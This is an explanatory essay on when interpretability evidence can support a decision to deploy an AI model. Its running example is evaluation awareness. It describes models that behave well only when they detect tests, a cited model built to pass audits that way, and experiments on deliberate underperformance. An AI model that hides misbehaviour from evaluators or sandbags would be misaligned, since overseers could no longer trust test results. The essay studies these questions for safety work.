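# What evidence makes an interpretability claim sound enough to support a safety judgement

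## What an interpretability claim says and how it reaches a safety judgement

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model rather than what it outputs. An interpretability claim is a statement about those inner workings, for instance that a language model's layers encode whether a sentence is true, or that a certain group of its components performs addition. Developers, outside auditors and governments increasingly cite such claims when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Whether a claim can support that judgement depends on its exact content and on what else must be true for a conclusion about safety to follow.

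Most of what follows uses one example, in which a developer runs safety tests on a language model and the model behaves well. The model may have behaved well because it generally does, or because it recognised the tests as tests. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it in its output, and developers have reported it in released models. If the good behaviour depended on it, the test results are much weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

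### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text it is given. It does this through a very long series of multiplications and additions, with some simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Training sets the weights, and after training they stay the same for every user and prompt. The intermediate results are called activations, and the network computes new ones for each input.

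In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text enters as tokens (words or parts of words), and each token gets its own list of numbers, often thousands long. Each layer computes something from these lists and adds the result back to them. The list after layer 30 is therefore the starting list plus everything the first 30 layers added. This running total is called the residual stream, and most of the tools below work on it.

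Anyone who has the model can read all of these numbers, but they come without labels. Developers design the training process and don't need to understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how one neuron, a single position in such a list, often responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or small subspaces in the activations that represent a concept. A direction specifies how much of each number in the list to add or subtract.

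### Tools that read the activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one for test recognition in six models whose weights anyone can download. They took 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as ordinary use (talking to a real user, say) and the other as an evaluation. They recorded the activations a(x) at the last token of each prompt, subtracted the evaluation version x⁻ from the ordinary version x⁺, averaged the 16 differences, and scaled the result to length one:

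v = (1/16) Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)],  v̂ = v / ‖v‖

A prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with v̂, and a low score means the activations look like those of a test. The team then scored new prompts, half from an honesty benchmark and half from logs of real chats. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

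*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether much cruder signals could match a similar probe on the model Llama-3.3-70B. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.517 for a random direction.

Unlike a probe, which finds only the concept researchers set out to look for, a sparse autoencoder needs no concept to start from. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each list of activations by combining a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "exam questions". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Someone interested in test recognition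 would search such a dictionary for features that are active on test prompts and inactive elsewhere.

Circuit analysis studies how a network's parts work together. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one task. A circuit for test recognition might include some attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) that pick up cues such as answer options marked A to D, a later layer that combines the cues, and the connections from that layer to the components that select the next word. This example is made up, but real circuits have this form.

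### Tools that change the activations

Reading activations shows what goes together with what. To find out what depends on what, researchers have to interfere with the computation.

The bluntest way is ablation: blanking a component, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and seeing how the output changes. If the model stopped behaving well on tests after someone blanked its test-recognition direction, its good behaviour there depended on that direction.

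Patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input. A researcher runs the model on the evaluator version of a prompt, saves the activations at one layer, runs the real-user version, and swaps the saved activations in partway through. Barez and colleagues define the effect as a simple difference:

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

Here M is any single number computed from the output, such as the probability that the model refuses a request. If the swap makes the model respond to the real-user prompt as it does to the evaluator prompt, then something at that layer contributes to the difference between the two responses.

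Steering adds a chosen direction, at a chosen strength, to a model's activations while it is writing. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models towards the test side of v̂. A separate language model graded the outputs from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Without steering, at least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0. Steering raised the average grade by as much as 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B and about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B, but only 0.2 in the larger Olmo3-32B. The effect was irregular in Qwen3-32B, which produced no output at some settings.

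### Four kinds of claim

The same tools can support quite different sentences, and it matters a lot which one somebody is asserting. For the model under test, the four main kinds look like this:

- Something is present inside the model. "The activations at layer 20 carry information about whether the prompt is a test."
- Something causes a behaviour. "The model refuses more often on tests because of that information."
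- The model runs a particular algorithm. "The model looks for signs of a test, adds them up, and gives its careful answer when the total passes a threshold."
- Something dangerous is absent. "No part of the model makes it behave worse once it takes the testing to be over."

A probe provides evidence about the first kind, but the result depends on what the probe has to predict. One possible task is to distinguish benchmark questions from user chats. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) instead used ten probes to predict when a model would emit a certain marker. The best probe reached a median of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built by contrasting prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56, roughly what guessing would give.

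A causal claim needs an intervention, and it should specify which behaviour the intervention changed. Heidari and colleagues showed that their direction affects what models write about being under evaluation. This doesn't show whether it affects how well they behave. Nguyen and colleagues tested something closer to conduct. They instructed their model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to reverse the drop. Steering along probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25%, mostly with features labelled as concerning deception, testing or multiple-choice answers. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%. Emoticons are not a plausible reason for the underperformance, so a higher score after steering a feature isn't enough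 to show that the concept in its label caused it.

The third kind of claim goes further than the second because it describes the steps between input and output, not just one thing that matters along the way. The fourth kind claims that something is absent from the whole network. One good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists, but a claim of absence has to cover the components nobody has looked at and the inputs nobody has tried.

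Researchers often move from one kind of claim to another without noticing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims into three levels taken from the study of causality, rising from association to the effects of interventions to counterfactuals (what this very run would have produced if one thing had been different). In their example, a probe that predicts refusals supports the claim "Refusal is decodable from this layer" but not the claim that the layer computes refusal. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, with a language model doing the main annotation, they found that the wording of 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method could support. The share falls to 47% if one accepts conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at ten papers and found none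 with a section stating the assumptions its causal claims rely on. Their summary is "Validation is not identification", meaning that a good score on a test of an explanation doesn't show that the explanation is the right one.

### What behavioural tests leave open

Behavioural tests are easy to run and cover a wide range of cases, and Barez and colleagues treat internal analysis as a complement to them. They also list several limits of testing alone. Benchmark questions leak into training data and inflate the scores. Two models can give identical answers even though one relies on a shortcut that fails when the inputs change. Tests also don't show where a capability is located in the model, so they give little help to someone who wants to remove one capability and leave the others intact.

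Test recognition is the most awkward of these problems. Suppose that model A always behaves well, and that model B behaves well only when it detects a test. The two produce the same outputs on every test that B detects, so more tests of that kind cannot tell them apart. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that different policies can look alike in testing and diverge in deployment as long as a model can infer from its input that it is being evaluated. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version of model B, built on Llama-3, that detects tests from explicit traces of evaluation. Standard audits could not distinguish it from an aligned baseline.

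Internal evidence could in principle distinguish model A from model B, because their internals must differ. B detects whether it is being tested and changes its behaviour accordingly. A may also detect this, as a capable model probably would, in which case the difference lies in how each model uses that information, and a probe alone won't find it. Behavioural tests also cannot verify that a capability is absent, as Barez and colleagues note, though they can confirm that one is present.

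### From a finding to a decision to deploy

Findings about a model's internals can directly affect a release decision. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Roger Grosse of Anthropic considered how a developer might argue that a model with sophisticated strategic abilities is safe, though he did not offer the sketch as company policy. Under one rule in the sketch, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one if "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, activate "more than a handful of times in deployment". This rule assumes that the developer can identify such features. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find them, given that they should almost never activate on harmless outputs.

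Safety engineers set out the justification for deploying a system in a document called a safety case. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), this justification consists of claims, argument and evidence, and the argument must be both valid (the conclusion follows from the premises) and sound (the premises are also true). *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides an early template for the part of a safety case that concerns interpretability. It requires an explanation of the right type that is faithful to the model and reaches the right people at the right time in a form they can use. The template stops at the conclusion that a system is interpretable enough, but the argument here must also support a decision about whether to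 deploy the system.

Back to the example, then. A team finds that the test-recognition signal stayed low throughout its safety tests. It concludes that the good behaviour was not a performance for the testers, and that the model can go out. Written out in full, the argument has seven premises:

1. The terms have definitions. "Recognises a test" has a stated meaning, and the team has said what observation would show the claim to be false.
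2. The structure is real. The direction belongs to the network's own computation and is not an artefact of the prompts or the method that produced it.
3. It causes the behaviour. When the signal is high, it changes how the model acts. If it had no effect on conduct, a low reading would be no comfort.
4. No rival explanation fits as well. A low reading means that the model did not recognise the tests, and not, for example, that these tests happened to lack exam-style formatting.
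5. The team missed nothing relevant. The model has no second route by which it could register a test and adjust its behaviour.
6. The finding holds in use. It stays true for real users' prompts, for long conversations, and for whatever version of the model is actually running.
7. The remaining risk is acceptable. Given the chance that one of the premises above is wrong, and the harm that would follow, release is still justified for this purpose.

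Therefore the team may deploy the model.

The inference fails if any premise is false, so even very convincing evidence that the signal drives behaviour (premise 3) can't make up for a second, unnoticed signal (premise 5). Doubts also accumulate. Suppose that each of the first six premises has a 90% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all six are true is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and somebody has to weigh that figure under premise 7. If the inference fails, the model may still be safe, but this finding gives no reason to think so, and the case for release has to rest on something else.

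## Whether a trained network can be described as an algorithm

A researcher might claim that a model detects signs of a test, adds them up, and answers carefully when the total passes a threshold. This claim describes an algorithm, so it can be true only if the network contains a procedure with definite steps that a person could write down. Training doesn't guarantee that, because it adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, however messy the computation that produces them.

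Researchers have hoped for years to find such procedures. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into "human-readable source code".

### What the thesis adds to a trivial fact

In one sense every network is already an algorithm, because its weights and the code that multiplies them form a program that a person could in principle run on paper. But a list of billions of multiplications doesn't explain how the network works, so the thesis has to be about some other description.

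The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing machine. For a pocket calculator they look like this:

- The computational level is what the machine computes and why. The calculator adds.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents the inputs and what steps it takes. The calculator stores numbers in binary and carries from one digit to the next.
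- The implementation level is the physical machinery, here transistors.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies these levels to neural networks. Researchers know the implementation level almost completely, since it consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. The computational level is often easy to state, at least for a narrow task. The thesis concerns the algorithmic level, which lies between these two.

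Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a description of a network as an algorithm should be "runnable", meaning that someone could turn it into working code, and that its intermediate steps should match the network's activations layer by layer. They call this match explanatory faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness is weaker and requires only that the outputs agree. A printed table of sums agrees with a calculator on every sum it lists, but it would be a false account of how the calculator works. The description also has to be much shorter than the network, which is possible only if the network has regularities.

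Whether such descriptions exist for most of what a network does is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the principle of explanatory optimism. Its strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to a network's behaviour, and its weak version that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the computation but which people could not understand however well they were explained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture that the field depends on and do not argue that it is true. They concede in a footnote that models may have memorised some answers or may use "bags of faulty heuristics".

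The difference between the two versions matters a great deal for a safety judgement, because the weak version could be true of a model whose only unintelligible mechanism is the dangerous one.

Some sceptics think even the weak version is hopeless, because the best models are bound to be too complex for any explanation to be both faithful and useful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. That is a good reason to look for such explanations, but only work on actual networks can show whether they can be found.

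### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success is a very small transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and had to predict the answers for the rest.

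The procedure they found treats the numbers as positions on a clock face with 113 hours:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The network's first layer stores cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the first number a, and the same for the second number b, where w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k.
2. Add the angles, using the identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar one for the sine.
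3. For every possible answer c, compute cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. Add up these cosines over the different values of k, and choose the c with the highest total.

With k = 1, the number 50 is at 159.3° and 80 is at 254.9°. These angles add up to 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°, the position of 17. With only one k, the neighbouring answers score almost as well as 17 (16 and 18 both get 0.998). The network used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

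Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this. The weights that turn neuron activations into output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the whole. Along each of those directions, the predicted trigonometric function explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations. A simple formula in one frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well. When the team replaced those neurons with their formulas, the loss (the prediction error that training minimises) rose by only 3% and the accuracy didn't change.

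They also deleted the ten directions from the network, which raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability. Deleting everything except those ten directions halved the loss.

This is about as good as evidence for an algorithm gets. But in the last result, the cleaned-up procedure does the task better than the network, so it cannot be an exact description of the network and must leave out some of its clutter. The team could tell that the clutter is harmless here because there were only 12,769 inputs to check.

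The training history is another reason to be careful about describing the network as a single algorithm. The network first memorised its training pairs. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, it developed the circular procedure but still performed poorly on new pairs. Training removed the memorised answers only after that. For thousands of passes, the network therefore contained parts of two procedures, and "it adds on a circle" would have been an incomplete description.

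The conditions were also unusually favorable. Nanda and colleagues note that the task needed a single circuit and that the analysis still took a lot of manual work. The mathematics of the task was familiar too. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not every modular operation has a known analytical algorithm, so it measures how strongly a few frequencies dominate the network rather than whether the network follows a particular set of steps.

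### The clock and the pizza

Other researchers found the same kind of structure elsewhere. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis from addition to other group operations, which combine elements under similar rules. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the frequencies in a recurrent network, which has a quite different design, and showed by changing the weights that high accuracy depended on those frequencies.

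But a network can put numbers on a circle and still add them in another way. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They called the procedure above the clock. The alternative, which they called the pizza, doesn't multiply sines and cosines at the start. It takes the average of the two points on the circle, in other words their midpoint:

½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

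The same holds for the sines, so the midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on a + b, and later steps can recover the answer from that line. The first factor, which depends on a − b, is the difference from the clock. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint falls near the centre and carries very little signal. On the 113-hour face with k = 1, the factor for 0 and 56 is only 0.014. A pizza network needs its other frequencies to handle such pairs.

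The clock and pizza procedures both get the sums right and leave circles in the network's first layer, so finding the circles is not enough to tell which procedure a network uses. Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, while those with attention fixed to be uniform tended to use the pizza. Some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm that covers the variants. It recounts how earlier results had differed even on modular addition, with simple networks without attention using about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, and one-layer transformers using far fewer.

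I don't think there is a fact about whether these networks run one algorithm or two until somebody says how much detail counts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The right scale depends on the question. To find out which sums a network is likely to get wrong, one needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, but that detail isn't needed to find out whether it has merely memorised its answers.

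### Arithmetic in language models

The networks above only do addition. A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and its arithmetic looks less orderly.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, studied several open models, including Llama 3. It concluded that the models do arithmetic by combining many partial rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising sums or following a general method. For 47 + 85, one neuron might respond when the result lies between 130 and 150, and another when the result is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer scores highest because it fits the most rules. When the researchers disabled neurons whose rules applied to a given sum, accuracy on that sum fell more than when they disabled the same number of other neurons.

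In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced its computation with a substitute network built from more readable features, then checked the results by intervening on the model itself. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, while the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1.

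This evidence does not straightforwardly count against the thesis. "Estimate the size, look up the last digit, combine the two" is a short algorithm. Even a bag of heuristics is an algorithm if someone lists every rule, though the list may be too long to be useful. These studies do count against the assumption that a model with the right answers uses the method a person would expect. This matters in practice because carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas a collection of rules about ranges and endings can fail on sums they don't cover.

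Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to decompose whole networks towards work with more immediate uses in safety (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A more pessimistic possibility is that ordinary training tends to produce disordered networks even when a tidy solution exists. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argue for this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), using tiny networks that each draw one picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The team trained the others in the standard way to draw the same pictures.

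The networks produced almost identical outputs but were organised differently inside. In the network behind a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the conventionally trained copy, changing a weight mostly distorted the picture in ways with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be separate interfere with each other.

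The experiment shows that a network can produce a perfect output with either kind of organisation. Kumar and colleagues offer fracture in large models as a hypothesis, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about how common it is. Reusing parts is more useful in a model trained on a huge variety of text than in a network that only has to draw one skull, where a separate control for the mouth brings no benefit.

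### The case that neurons are readable after all

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the apparent disorder in neural networks came from misreading them.

The usual view started from neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same ones. If that is right, concepts are grouped into neurons almost arbitrarily, and researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate them before they can study the network.

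Cammarata helped to establish this view and now rejects it for InceptionV1. He blames the network's design and weak tools. When he retrained the model with more recent design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, where earlier work had found almost none. He attributes most of the remaining oddities to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's role grows by small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

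He makes a similar claim about language models. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says these figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as a single function and how many weak activations are included.

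His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then studied a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether the descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The alternative passages were random text, though, which makes the task easier than telling two closely related topics apart. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

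In separate work under Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons do to the output as well as what makes them fire (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap read these lists with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

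One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so these seemingly unrelated uses share a function. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. In a companion post, they test neurons as tools for auditing models.

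Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1 and may have similar design problems. But readability would then depend on the design, and outsiders often don't know the design of commercial models. testingthewaters makes the related point that nobody outside the labs can tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

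### Readable parts and the program they make up

Suppose that Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron. Would that give us the algorithm?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used methods that neuroscientists use on brains to analyse a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, as it ran three video games, including Donkey Kong. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only one game. These transistors do small general jobs, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games happened to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are specific to that game. The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data but did not recover the organisation of the chip that its designers already knew.

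Every part of that chip is readable, since a transistor is a switch, and an algorithmic description certainly exists, because people wrote the programs. So when a set of methods fails to find an algorithm, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one. It is just as easy to find an algorithm that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to a body of work in which probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, and a random network is an obvious first choice.

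The number of parts also matters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. Even with a good one-line description of each neuron, explaining how the model chose one word would take about 286,000 lines. Goodfire's original test kept about 7.8% of the expert neurons in its own model but left untouched a block that is always on. With that block included, the share is about 18%.

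Critics of Cammarata's essay have made the same complaint more bluntly. According to Newsroom America (2026), a news site that covered the reactions, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood. Potts called the essay little more than a hunch, though he doesn't think interpretability is impossible. Hilton's 0.01% doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton's figure is about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain, while Cammarata's is about how many neurons have a main job.

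### When "it runs this algorithm" is good enough

All these descriptions leave something out, but that alone doesn't make them bad descriptions. Engineers treat gas molecules as if they had no size, which works well until the pressure gets high. "The network adds on a circle" is also a good idealisation, because it is far shorter than a full description of the network, its steps correspond to parts of the network that researchers can find and delete, and its errors are small on every possible input.

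Nobody can check a language model on every input, so researchers report an average, such as a 2.9% rise in loss, which doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose a description says that a model counts the signs of a test and answers carefully when the count is above a threshold, and this correctly predicts the model's behavior on 97,000 of 100,000 prompts. The 3,000 misses might be scattered at random, in which case they are probably noise. Or they might all come from long coding tasks with no human present, in which case the model has a second rule that the description omits. The score is 97% in both cases, so a safety team needs to examine the misses as well as count them. It should also use formal methods to test the intermediate steps, because different algorithms can give the same answers, as the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition do.

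Some safety claims depend more on explanatory optimism than others. A team can show that one direction in the activations makes a model more careful without describing the rest of the network as an algorithm. The team only has to show that the direction is real and has that effect, which could be true even if explanatory optimism is false in general. A claim that nothing else in the model responds to tests depends far more on explanatory optimism, because it covers the whole network.

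## What "intelligent", "believes" and "deceives" must mean before internal evidence can count

A team that finds a direction in a model's activations and reports that the model "recognises" tests is using a word people normally apply to each other. The same is true of "believes" and "deceives". Someone has to decide what must be true of a network for such a word to apply, and that decision determines which internal facts are evidence for the claim. "Intelligent" is a good word to start with because its standard definitions differ on whether a machine's internals matter at all.

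### Three ways to define intelligence

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in a text for the course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, classes this as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, meaning one that depends only on what a system does or would do.

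Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the behavioural approach a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for an agent π is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π)

V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the score is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports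 the link to decision-making but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The weights would also be a problem for a safety team, because an agent could behave terribly in one complicated environment, such as a particular company's computer network, and its score would hardly change.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new task. Skill alone isn't enough, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to be highly skilled at any number of tasks without making it able to generalise. Applying this definition therefore requires knowing the system's built-in knowledge and experience as well as its performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that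 definitions based on performance alone may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's may be so tight that its benchmark measures skill at one kind of puzzle.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block defends a third view, which he calls psychologism: whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

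### Block's machine

To show this, Block described a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A large team of programmers writes out every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the next line. After each further reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

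The machine answers everything sensibly but, in Block's words, "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

Block's lookup machine is intelligent by Turing's standard, at least for tests of up to an hour. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent only by its rewards, so a table that stored a high-scoring agent's every response would get the same score until its entries ran out. Chollet's definition gives a different result because the programmers supplied all of the machine's skill in advance. The machine could appear to learn a new game during the conversation, but only because they had written out conversations in which Aunt Bertha learns it. Block himself concludes that the machine is not intelligent because it only looks up its responses.

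Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, shows this. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing Test on the ground that no memorising machine could pass it. Size is an obstacle, since by one estimate Block considers, the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what "intelligent" means.

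Real language models can't be tables of this kind. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) note in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that storing GPT-3's response to every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. They add that a system could still be partly like Block's machine, and models do memorise some of their training text.

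How a machine produces its answers matters even to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour alone. Such a definition covers behaviour on every input, but a tester sees only some of it. Suppose two machines each answer 1,000 arithmetic questions correctly, one by calculating and the other by looking up stored answers. The first machine's record is good evidence about question 1,001, because the same procedure will produce that answer too. The second machine stores each answer separately, so its record is evidence only about the entries tested. If the programmers stopped at four-digit numbers, it will fail on the first five-digit one. A release decision depends on predicting behaviour nobody has observed yet, and a behaviourist can use internal evidence for that without agreeing with Block about the meaning of "intelligent".

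### When a representation counts as a belief

Safety claims usually use narrower words than "intelligent", such as "believes" and "deceives". Researchers have built many truth probes, which read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and some researchers describe the result as what the model believes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

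The probe should be accurate on plain facts that the model can be expected to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth in a list of plain facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts like "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been detecting truth.

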